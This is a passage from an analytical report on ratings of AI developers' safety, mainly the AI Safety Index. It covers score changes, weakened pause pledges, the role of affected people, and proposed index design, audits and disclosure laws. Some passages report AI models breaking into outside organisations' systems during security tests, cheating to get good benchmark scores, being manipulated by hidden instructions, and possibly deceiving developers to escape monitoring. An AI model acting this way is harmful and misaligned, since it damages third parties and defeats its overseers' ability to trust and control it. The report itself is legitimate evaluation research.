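The institute keeps most indicators from one edition to the next so readers can follow each company's progress. The table shows the companies that appear in each of the last three editions.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
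| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| *Reviewers* | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Indicators* | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) had seven reviewers and 42 indicators. The United Nations University reported its grades as C for Anthropic, D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D- for xAI and F for Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all scored higher since then, but most of the increase came before December 2025.

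The panel has also changed with each edition. Two of the eight reviewers from December 2025 had left by July 2026, and one new reviewer had joined. If five people grade a dimension and a reviewer who grades a full letter too low replaces one who grades a full letter too high, every company's average on that dimension falls by 0.4. The scores of the top three companies fell by 0.01 to 0.07 between the last two editions, so these declines are not evidence that the companies became less safe.

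Grades for risk assessment fell at six of the eight companies graded in both editions and rose only at Meta, according to the letters in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Knutsen and colleagues expected a similarly widespread fall if V-Dem's experts had all become stricter. But no company ran trials to see whether its current model could help people do dangerous biological work, which could explain the leaders' lower grades even if the panel had not become stricter. Anthropic had run such trials for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7, the model that the panel graded. The lack of trials does not explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each fell from a D to an F, since neither had run them before.

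DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then lost most of the gain in the next seven. The December 2025 edition gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel. Both changes might have raised Chinese companies' scores, but both were still in place in July 2026, when DeepSeek's score fell. Its governance grade dropped from a D to an F. The institute's comments on governance show that reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies that disclosed little. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. A change in who graded governance could therefore have lowered DeepSeek's grade without any change at the company.

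An unchanged score can also hide progress. If reviewers expect more precautions as models become more dangerous, a company has to improve just to keep its grade. The grading scales are supposed to be absolute, but reviewers can't judge whether safeguards are adequate without considering what they must guard against. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so precautions that were adequate a year earlier may no longer have been adequate.

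### What the retreat from pause pledges cost

The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its commitments.

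The grades for safety frameworks barely reflect this criticism.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's grade went up in the same edition in which reviewers blamed it for weakening frameworks throughout the industry. They also praised its framework as the most detailed, with a named officer in charge and outside reviews of its risk reports. Presumably these strengths outweighed the loss of its promise to pause. The new reviewer may also have been more generous than the two who left. Nobody can work out how much the promise counted, because each reviewer's weights are unknown.

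Anthropic would still have ranked first after a severe penalty for its cancelled promise. It leads OpenAI by 0.38 points overall. Because the index gives its six domains equal weight, Anthropic's score for safety frameworks would have had to fall by six times that lead, or 2.28 points, for the two to tie. That would have taken it from a B- to the border between D- and F. A company can therefore make up for a cancelled promise with good grades in other domains.

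How much a company should lose for this is disputed. The panel wants each company to promise to pause alone, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. Their condition is that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that others can verify. A company can argue that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. The panel replies that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom, because every company can wait for the others. A coordinated pause would probably achieve more than a unilateral one, but a conditional offer is a much weaker commitment because it requires nothing of a company until the others agree.

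### Points for cooperating with the publisher

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern the institute's own activities. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. The institute lists that statement among its projects on its website. A company could take safety seriously and still oppose such a ban, or prefer to answer questions from a regulator.

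If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a thirtieth of the total. Moving from an F to an A on both would add about 0.13 points. Every gap between neighbouring companies in the ranking is larger than that, except the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and, as Cumming notes, its chief executive signed the statement. Alibaba Cloud did not answer the survey, so Z.ai's fifth place may depend on its cooperation with the publisher.

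The survey probably matters more through the other indicators, because a company can use it to supply evidence that is not public. The five companies that answered in 2026 took the top five places. Researchers who scored food companies' nutrition promises found a similar advantage for companies that took part. Meta answered after declining in the previous edition and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Both moves also had other causes. Meta published a fuller framework and more safety tests, and reviewers condemned xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people, including minors. Anthropic came first in July 2025 without answering the survey, so a company can do well without it if it publishes enough.

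The institute also campaigns on AI policy. TIME notes that 30,000 people signed the institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and one of the index's indicators grades companies on their engagement with safety laws. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several prominent panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and none of them works for a company on the list, but financially independent reviewers can still hold similar opinions.

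These opinions probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. A panel less worried about losing control of AI would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, but it would have had no obvious reason to put Mistral above Anthropic. The grades for frameworks are also some evidence against simple bias, because a panel determined to promote the publisher's call for a pause would be unlikely to have raised Anthropic's grade just after the company withdrew its promise.

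### The objection from open models

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The company argues that customers can add the safeguards their own work requires and that independent experts can inspect the models. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that the three Chinese companies, all in the lower part of the table, also release open models.

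Some indicators favour closed models. One is whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training, which is very difficult once customers have the model on their own computers. But most of Mistral's low grades have other causes. Mistral has not published a safety framework or whistleblower policy and did not answer the survey, all of which an open developer could do. On the evidence available, its openness explains part of its score for current harms and very little of its other grades.

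Tests of models' behaviour give the ranking some support. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker of 17 benchmarks that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. On a test of how often models cheat to get a good score, the seven best models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an open model from Z.ai was among the worst.

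But models from the same company can differ widely on the same tracker. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, while its Gemini 4 Argon resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads better than any other model. When attackers had up to 15 attempts, they succeeded against Argon in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. These models were also newer than the ones the panel had graded. A company's grade is therefore a poor guide to how any one of its models behaves.

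### Break-ins at the top-ranked companies

Events in the weeks after the July edition seemed to contradict it. Between July and September 2026, all four of the highest-ranked companies disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. METR investigated OpenAI's case, and Anthropic published its own assessment. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported Meta's and Google's confirmations.

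These accidents happened during tests of what models can do in a cyberattack, and a company that never runs such tests cannot have an accident in one. The accidents therefore do not by themselves show that the leading companies are less safe than those ranked below them. The institute's staff found no cybersecurity risk assessment published by DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral for the models that the panel graded. Z.ai had published one benchmark score, but not as part of a risk assessment, and xAI had reported two benchmarks. The leading companies also have some of the most capable models, which are more likely to succeed if they try to break into a system.

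Counts of disclosed incidents can mislead even when every report is true. Suppose company X runs 1,000 security tests, its models escape in 1% of them, and it reports every case. Company Y runs 50 tests, its models escape in 4%, and it reports half. X has disclosed ten incidents and Y has disclosed one, although Y's models are four times as likely to escape in a given test. To compare the two, an outsider would need to know how many tests each company ran, how dangerous those tests were and what share of the failures it disclosed.

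The incidents do not confirm the ranking either. The leaders may have reported their failures because they are more open, as their grades for information sharing would suggest, but a company may also report a break-in because the victim has noticed it or because it expects the news to leak. Silence from the other five companies does not show that they had anything to hide.

The incidents do reveal a gap in the indicators. The six for risk assessment cover whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to bring them out and whether outsiders take part. None covers whether the company can keep a model contained during the test. One existential-safety indicator comes close, covering controls on models in internal use, but it is one of four in that dimension and reviewers decide its weight. A company could therefore earn a good grade for risk assessment by running many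 dangerous tests in a badly isolated environment.

Reviewers will have to grade these events in the next edition, because the last one covered evidence only up to 3 June. A break-in could lower a company's grade for current harms, a category that now includes serious incidents, while prompt disclosure could raise its grade for information sharing. Reviewers will decide for themselves how much each should count, so a company that reports an accident cannot predict whether its total will rise or fall.

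## Where affected people can enter a rating, and where AI ratings leave them out

The organisations whose computer systems the AI models broke into will have no part in grading the developers responsible. People who bear the harm a rating covers could help choose its dimensions, set its weights, and supply or judge the evidence.

Affected people can contribute to a rating by choosing its dimensions, setting their weights or providing evidence. If a ministry rates hospitals, for example, patients might ask it to cover how staff speak to them, say how much this should count compared with survival rates, or describe how staff spoke to them. The choice of dimensions limits the other two. If the rating leaves out how staff speak to patients, patients cannot give it a weight, and nobody has a reason to collect evidence on it. HANCI's marble exercise let communities set weights but not choose dimensions,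 so those who wanted jobs included could not add them to the index.

### How people in poverty chose the dimensions

The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which covers more than 100 countries, has ten indicators of education, health and living standards. The OECD (2019) observed that people who have lived in poverty rarely help to create such measures. People with that experience did help in a study that the anti-poverty movement ATD Fourth World and the University of Oxford began in 2016 in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States.

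*The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty* (Bray, de Laat and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which each country had a research team of nine to fifteen members, including four to six with direct experience of poverty. The teams set up separate groups of people in poverty, practitioners who worked with them, and academics who studied poverty. Meeting separately gave people in poverty a chance to form their own views before they faced the professionals. The 1,091 participants included 665 adults and children in poverty.

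Bray, de Laat and colleagues report in *Realising poverty in all its dimensions* that the groups of people in poverty generally met for 14 hours or more, while academics and practitioners sometimes met for only half a day. The groups used photographs, body maps and word lists to work out what poverty consists of. They then sorted the results on cards and compared them in pairs to form dimensions.

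Next, team members with experience of poverty summarised what the groups in poverty had said, and the practitioners and academics did the same for their own groups. Each country's team merged its three summaries into a national list, then spent two or three days discussing it with representatives of the groups. The six lists had 71 dimensions in total. In September 2018, 32 delegates from the six countries met for a week and agreed on nine dimensions that applied in all of them.

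| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Disempowerment | Having little control over one's life and depending on others |
| Suffering in body, mind and heart | Illness, fear, shame and despair |
| Struggle and resistance | The daily effort and ingenuity it takes to survive |
| Institutional maltreatment | Public and private bodies that ignore, humiliate or harm people in poverty |
| Social maltreatment | Blame and stigma from neighbours, classmates or relatives |
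| Unrecognised contributions | Work, care and skills that others overlook |
| Lack of decent work | Unsafe, irregular or degrading jobs |
| Insufficient and insecure income | Too little money, or money that comes unpredictably |
| Material and social deprivation | Lack of food, housing, schooling, healthcare or transport |

Bray and colleagues count three of the nine as already present in the MPI, presumably the last three. That count seems too high, because the MPI leaves out income and has no indicator of work. The other six describe how poverty feels and how people treat those who live in it. The MPI would show no deprivation for a French family that has clean water and a school place for every child but stays away from the town hall because officials are rude to them.

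Participants influenced the result. The researchers could have treated unrecognised contributions as a form of social or institutional maltreatment, but participants "argued fiercely" for a separate dimension. Many also rejected the words "coping" and "resilience", which they associated with the demands of welfare offices, and settled on "resistance".

It is less clear how much of the list only people in poverty could have supplied. Academics had already found psychological stress and social isolation in survey data, and in 2007 Oxford researchers had listed empowerment among five missing dimensions. The journal article gives only the merged list, so readers cannot tell which group first proposed each dimension. But earlier researchers had not tried to measure the suffering and struggle that these participants put at the centre of poverty.

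The agreement between countries is also less striking than it looks, because the delegates met to find common ground. They had to set aside two dimensions that did not fit, one from Bangladesh (natural disasters and pollution) and one from Tanzania (beliefs about witchcraft). The researchers treated these as factors that modify poverty. A later study in China, which involved only people in poverty, found similar dimensions, although one of the Oxford researchers also worked on it.

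The dimensions of poverty can also differ between groups of people. In exploratory work with 97 children in Bangladesh and Tanzania, the researchers found two dimensions missing from the adults' list: lacking care and protection, and sacrificing one's own goals for the family.

A dimension can still be lost when someone has to find data for it. People in poverty often raised social and institutional maltreatment in discussions held to develop an earlier index, the Individual Deprivation Measure. The finished index captures both only indirectly, which Bray and colleagues attribute mainly to its reliance on existing measures. Their own study stopped before this stage and did not set indicators, weights or a rule for aggregation. The French statistics office has since added questions on institutional maltreatment to a national survey, according to an article published by MPPN, a network of policymakers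 who work on poverty measures.

### Who grades the AI developers

The Future of Life Institute chose the seven reviewers of its AI Safety Index for their expertise and independence, and describes the panel as geographically diverse. Of the six academics, two work in Montreal, two in the United States, one in Oxford and one in Beijing. The seventh reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns on issues such as algorithmic bias. She comes closest to speaking for the public, but the institute selected her the same way as the others. The two ratings based on rubrics have no outside panel, since the researchers who ran them also did the scoring.

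Users harmed by chatbots have no formal role in the index, and the institute surveys the companies but not their users. Reviewers do consider what happened to some of them. The July 2026 edition added an indicator for serious incidents, and reviewers cited lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. These cases reached the panel because people sued or journalists reported on them. A user who suffered the same harm without a lawsuit or news coverage would probably not appear in the evidence.

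If reviewers weighted all nine indicators of current harms equally, serious incidents would make up 1/54 of the total score, or 1.9%. On the same assumption, the two indicators on the institute's own activities would together count for nearly twice as much. Reviewers can give incidents more weight, and their comments on xAI suggest they did.

None of the index's 37 indicators covers the pay or conditions of data workers, who label the examples that models learn from and screen disturbing material. Nor does any indicator deal directly with people whose benefit claim or job application a computer has rejected, though one benchmark includes fairness among other qualities. This second omission is partly a matter of scope, because the agency or employer that makes the decision is often not the company that built the model.

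People in countries without leading AI developers also have little influence on the index. The institute includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and none of the six academics works in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. But AI can harm people far from any developer. The panel criticised Anthropic's military work partly because of a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

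The institute acknowledges that its current-harms dimension "likely understates the true scope of harm", and one reviewer called the dimension "not a fully representative assessment". Four of the dimension's nine indicators are benchmarks, which measure how a model behaves in a standard test. The institute lists harms that such tests miss, including psychosis associated with chatbots, users losing the ability to think for themselves, effects on schools, environmental costs and the concentration of power. It intends to cover more of these harms in future.

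Affected people could help with some of these omissions. Families and teachers may notice a teenager's dependence on a chatbot long before a researcher designs a benchmark for it. They are less likely to know how much electricity the chatbot uses or how much power its developer has gained. The institute invites suggestions from all readers but says feedback from regulators and policy professionals is particularly valuable.

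### What experts and the public worry about

Who sits on an expert panel matters more if experts and the public worry about different things. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted from August to October 2024. The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences.

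| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the country positively over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
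| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

Experts and the public were about equally concerned about bias and false information, and majorities of both feared that the government would regulate AI too little. They differed most on jobs and human connection. A panel of such experts would probably give these two less weight than the public would, and the AI Safety Index has no indicator for either. Leaving out jobs is defensible in a safety index, but the loss of human connection is closer to the harms that the institute admits it is missing.

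However, people don't necessarily want a safety index to give the most weight to what worries them most. Someone may worry most about losing their job and still want the index to concentrate on disasters. The AI Safety Index's reviewers are also unlikely to be typical of AI experts. David Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. The panel may well be more worried about catastrophic risk than the public is.

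A more varied panel of experts would narrow the gap between experts and the public only slightly. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to affect the country positively. The overall figure of 56% implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%, still 33 points above the public's 17%. Experts' views also differed by employer. At universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. McClain and colleagues had too few Black or Hispanic experts to report those groups' views separately, and the results represent only the experts who replied.

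### Local researchers in 135 countries

The Global Index on Responsible AI, which rates governments, gives people outside the main AI powers a much larger role. The South African think tank that publishes it hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect the evidence for the second edition, published in July 2026 (Global Center on AI Governance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*).

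The press release reports 68,000 data points. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) reports more than 150 researchers and 100,000 data points, perhaps because these figures include coordinators, reviewers and the material they checked. Over 1,000 people applied to join the project. The training covered gender equality, children's rights and the rights of people with disabilities.

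The first edition also relied on 160 researchers around the world, who gathered data on 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research. Regional organisations supervised the work. One of them, the Georgian institute IDFI, was responsible for 12 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. According to its *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2023), IDFI trained the national researchers and checked whether the indicators suited the region, so local knowledge could influence the indicators as well as the evidence.

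A local researcher can read laws in the original language and may know which agencies exist only on paper. The second edition found evidence of implementation for only 55% of the AI policies in force. It also found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries.

But having one researcher per country brings back V-Dem's problem of strict and lenient experts. Researchers may disagree, for instance, about whether a pilot project counts as implementation. Shared training and review should reduce such differences, and many of the questions are factual, such as whether a law exists, so they leave less room for judgement than V-Dem's. Where judgement is necessary, V-Dem's minimum of five experts is safer.

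Local researchers may also not be affected people themselves. A lawyer in Nairobi may know Kenya's data protection law well without ever having lost a benefit because of an algorithm. The index took its indicators from international agreements such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and its builders checked the framework with civil society organisations that work on digital rights. Those organisations can speak for affected people, but consulting them is different from choosing dimensions with affected people, as the poverty study did.

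The Global Center on AI Governance has begun a separate project that comes closer to that, holding learning circles with community organisations to classify and record the harm AI does to women and girls. A rating could use the results to choose its dimensions, although this one does not yet do so.

### The case against participation

Someone who has lost a benefit because of an automated decision usually cannot judge whether a developer's tests would reveal that a model can help make a biological weapon. The Global Center on AI Governance surveyed 3,095 people in South Africa and found that about two thirds had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. This is a good reason to leave the grading of technical tests to specialists, but not to exclude affected people from choosing which dimensions an index rates, because they can describe how an automated decision harmed them without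 knowing how the system works.

The weight given to present harm against a possible catastrophe should depend partly on how likely the catastrophe is, which is a question for experts. It also depends on values, where the OECD handbook's preference for ordinary voters applies. The poverty study suggests that people without academic training can work on complicated questions with specialists if they get enough time and support.

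Affected people can also have conflicts of interest. A family that is suing a developer should not grade it, but can supply evidence or help choose which dimensions the index rates.

An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including the reviewers, so there is no separate group of affected people to consult. Nobody has lived through one, so nobody has the kind of knowledge that people in poverty brought to the Oxford study. Both facts weaken the case for seeking out particular groups to assess existential safety. But if everyone bears the risk, everyone has a claim to help decide how much of it is acceptable. Estimating the chance of losing control of an AI system is a technical task, while setting a limit on that chance, as Stuart Russell did at one in a hundred million, is also a judgement about how much risk people should have to accept.

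A group of 665 people does not represent everyone who lives in poverty. How much this matters depends on what the group is doing. One well-documented case can show that a rating omits a kind of harm, and a survey can then establish how common that harm is. Setting weights requires a representative sample, because choosing different participants can change the average, as it could have in HANCI's marble exercise. The same objection applies to the weights that the AI Safety Index's seven expert reviewers choose, since they are not a representative sample either.

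The most serious objection is that consultation is often token. HANCI's marbles had no effect on the published ranking. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, only 27% of countries have working arrangements for civil society to take part in AI governance. The Global Network Initiative's *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* describes an initiative launched in 2025 to bring underrepresented groups into AI governance. The initiative's first goal was to give academics and civil society more influence at the February 2026 summit in India. Taking part in a summit may help people to be heard, but it does not oblige anyone to change a decision.

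One way to detect token consultation is to ask what would have been different without it. In the poverty study, the difference was a dimension that participants insisted on and the researchers could have left out. Five coordinators still wrote the international report, but the national teams approved it before publication.

Participation of this kind is slow and expensive. Adapting the method for six countries took two years, and the teams gave each person new to research a companion for support. The AI Safety Index appears about twice a year, and in 2026 its reviewers received their grading sheets on the last day of evidence collection. That schedule leaves no time to repeat such an exercise for every edition. But the index's dimensions change little between editions, so affected people could help choose them without taking part every time.

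## What the cases imply for an index of AI developers' safety commitments

The table compares nine ratings by who made the judgements and how anyone checked them.

| Rating | What it rates | Who scores | Who sets the weights | Test against conduct or outcomes | Part for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANCI | Governments' action on hunger and nutrition | Researchers, from official data | Researchers | Only against earlier trends in stunting | Chose weights that the ranking did not use |
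| GHS Index | Countries' readiness for outbreaks | Researchers, from public documents | 21 experts in 2019, equal weights in 2021 | Yes, against Covid-19 deaths, with mixed results | None |
| V-Dem | How democratic countries are | Usually five or more experts per question | V-Dem's researchers | Yes, against elections and other observable facts | Most experts come from or live in the country |
| ESG ratings | Companies' environmental, social and governance records | Each agency's analysts | Each agency | Mostly compared with one another | None reported |
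| BIA-Obesity | Food companies' nutrition promises | Researchers, with evidence from companies | Researchers | Yes, against products, with no clear link | None reported |
| White House study | Whether AI developers kept eight promises | Two researchers, independently | Equal for all 30 indicators | Scores rest on conduct that companies disclosed | None |
| SaferAI | Wording of AI developers' safety frameworks | Two researchers, with review by colleagues | SaferAI's researchers | No | None |
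| AI Safety Index | AI developers' promises, tests and harms | Seven outside reviewers | Equal for dimensions, each reviewer's own for indicators | No | None, though one reviewer leads a youth campaign |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Governments' AI policies | One local researcher per country | Its publisher | None reported | Builders consulted civil society groups |

In every case, the index's builders or people they chose set the weights behind the published score. Researchers could compare promises with results only for food companies and in the pandemic, and they found little connection between the two.

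Weights mattered far more in HANCI than at the top of the GHS Index or the AI Safety Index. Among ESG agencies, they mattered much less than differences in how the agencies judged the same companies. The builders of a new index of AI developers cannot know in advance whether the choice of weights or differing judgements will be the worse problem, so they have to guard against both.

### Three scores for each developer

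The index should start with separate scores for a company's promises, its practice and how thoroughly outsiders have verified it.

Suppose a company says it will not release a model before testing whether the model can help make biological weapons. The wording of that rule counts towards promise, and running the test on the newest model counts towards practice. If an outside laboratory repeats part of the test, that counts towards verification. The AI Safety Index combines all three kinds of evidence into one grade.

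### A fixed rubric and a record of weakened promises

The index's publisher should set out in a public rubric what earns credit. It should also cite the document behind each score, as SaferAI does. The rubric will still need revising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most advanced AI. Whenever the publisher changes the rubric, it should rescore the previous edition under the new one, as the GHS Index's researchers did in 2021, so that readers can tell whether a score moved because the company changed or because the rubric did.

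Scoring only the current text also hides promises that a company has withdrawn. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of safety frameworks from 12 developers and traced 710 promises through 12 revisions. Of 306 substantive changes to existing promises, 230 weakened the promise, removed it or moved it to another document. The developers also added 173 new promises, so those 230 made up just under half of all changes.

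Readers could rarely have learned this from the companies. Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not identify 64% of the substantive changes on a strict reading, which excludes changes described only in general terms, and 30% on a lenient reading, which includes them. Google DeepMind, for instance, announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels in the revision that dropped a doubling in the pace of AI research as an example. On the strict reading, the accounts missed 70% of weakened promises and 52% of strengthened ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models helped with the coding and ran all the checks on it, and no second person coded independently. Recoding a sample with two other models changed the percentages by only a few points.

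The index should therefore keep a public record of each weakened promise, with the old wording, the new wording and the company's explanation. This would be easier if companies published marked-up copies of each revision. Anthropic's marked-up copy of version 3.1 of its policy showed all five substantive changes, while its written summaries left out two. The company published no marked-up copy of version 3.0, which made 86 substantive changes.

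The index should report this record alongside the promise score, without lowering the score. Otherwise, a company that had promised a lot and withdrawn some of it could score below one that had never promised anything. Mistral, for example, could not lose points for weakening a framework, because it has not published one.

### Reviewers who grade the same cases

Even a detailed rubric leaves room for judgement, so several reviewers should grade every company independently before they discuss the grades. A small error can change the ranking, as the example of the invented bodies A, B and C shows. With equal weights, B leads the other two by 0.033, so a reviewer who underrates B by 0.05 on all three scores but rates A and C correctly puts B last. If the reviewer underrates all three bodies by 0.05, the order stays the same.

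A reviewer's low opinion of one company therefore distorts a ranking more than strictness toward all companies does. The publisher can limit this distortion by having each reviewer grade only one score, for every company. An error of 0.05 on a single score changes B's total by only 0.017, so B stays first.

Adding reviewers only partly corrects for one reviewer's bias if the publisher averages the grades. If one of three reviewers underrates B by 0.15 on everything, B's average falls by 0.05, but the median does not change if the other two agree. According to the World Bank's *More about us*, the bank's current assessment of business conditions usually takes the median of three to five experts' answers, and staff go back to the experts when they disagree too much to give a clear median. But a median can hide the grade of the one reviewer who has noticed a real problem, so the index should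 publish the lowest and highest grades too. The Future of Life Institute could do this without naming reviewers.

Panels also change between editions. If all reviewers, new and returning, graded the same few test cases each time, similar to V-Dem's invented countries, the results would show whether the panel had become stricter. The cases could be, for example, two superseded frameworks and two invented companies.

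### Several sets of weights

The publisher should then ask several groups how much weight to give promise, practice and verification. These could include the reviewers, a random sample of the public, and people harmed by AI products. Before asking, the publisher should test whether people understand the three scores in the same way, because some groups in HANCI's marble exercise put similar requests under different headings.

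Suppose three groups chose the three sets of weights from the original example. The table gives the resulting ranks, with the weights in the order promise, practice, verification.

| Body | Equal weights | 50/25/25 | 25/50/25 | Range of ranks | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (tied) | 1 | 3 | 1–3 | 0.3, practice |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 0.5, promise |
| C | 2 (tied) | 3 | 1 | 1–3 | 0.3, promise |

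The index would publish the ranges, so readers would see that B does fairly well whatever people value and that the order of A and C depends entirely on the weights. SaferAI's ranking would show G42 as third to fifth, because it falls two places when governance does not count.

The ranges depend on which groups the publisher asks. If a fourth group gave verification less than 20% of the weight and split the rest equally, B would come last. The publisher should therefore choose the groups before anyone has seen the scores.

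### Minimum scores that nothing can offset

A minimum score would stop A from offsetting poor practice with strong promises. Suppose no body that scores below 0.35 on any of the three measures can rank above a body that scores at least 0.35 on all of them. A falls short on practice and C falls short on promise, so B ranks first under all three sets of weights. Any minimum above 0.3 and up to 0.5 gives the same result.

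C has the best practice, but it has promised so little that it could abandon its precautions tomorrow without breaking a promise. An index of commitment should reflect that, even if the result seems harsh on C.

A minimum can also make a small difference in score decisive. A and C each miss 0.35 by only 0.05, so one generous reviewer could lift either of them over it. Minimums are safer when they rest on facts that reviewers can check, such as whether the company has published a framework, tested its newest model for dangerous abilities, and left outside evaluators free to publish their findings. Policies make poor minimums when careful people disagree about whether a company should adopt them, as with a promise to pause even if competitors do not.

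The level at which a minimum grade is set matters as much as the subject it covers. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have met a minimum of D on every dimension. None of the nine companies would have met a minimum of C-, so the rule would no longer have separated them.

### Reports that the law requires

Ratings of AI developers have depended on what companies chose to publish, but new laws give raters somewhat more information. *California SB 53* (2025) applies most strictly to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. When such a company releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. It must also justify any substantive change to its safety framework within 30 days, and may not make materially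 false statements about whether it follows the framework.

An index could use these reports to score what companies do, but the most revealing documents are not public. Companies send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, usually every three months, and the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the state will publish yearly figures on serious incidents, but without naming companies.

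The definition of an incident is also narrow. If a model broke into another organisation's computers without injuring anyone, the break-in would count only in special cases, such as when it caused more than $1 billion of damage or the model deceived its own developer to escape monitoring. The break-ins during security tests in 2026 may therefore never appear, even in the anonymous figures.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies could base public disclosures on these confidential reports, with sensitive parts removed. An index could give credit for such disclosures. But the paper acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports without access to the models, and the Californian law does not require outside evaluation.

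European rules have a similar limit. As Zhu notes, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send each new version of their framework to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A changelog written in general terms would satisfy this rule, but general descriptions often left readers unable to tell what had changed. Zhu proposes that companies list each changed promise and say whether it became stronger or weaker.

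The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of these requests concerned independent outside evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received the requests, so a rating can use their answers only if someone publishes them.

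### Auditors and levels of assurance

Outside auditors could check what a company does not publish. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

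The companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could both truthfully say they had an auditor even if one had allowed a far deeper inspection than the other. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not signed.

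*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that would make such differences visible. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
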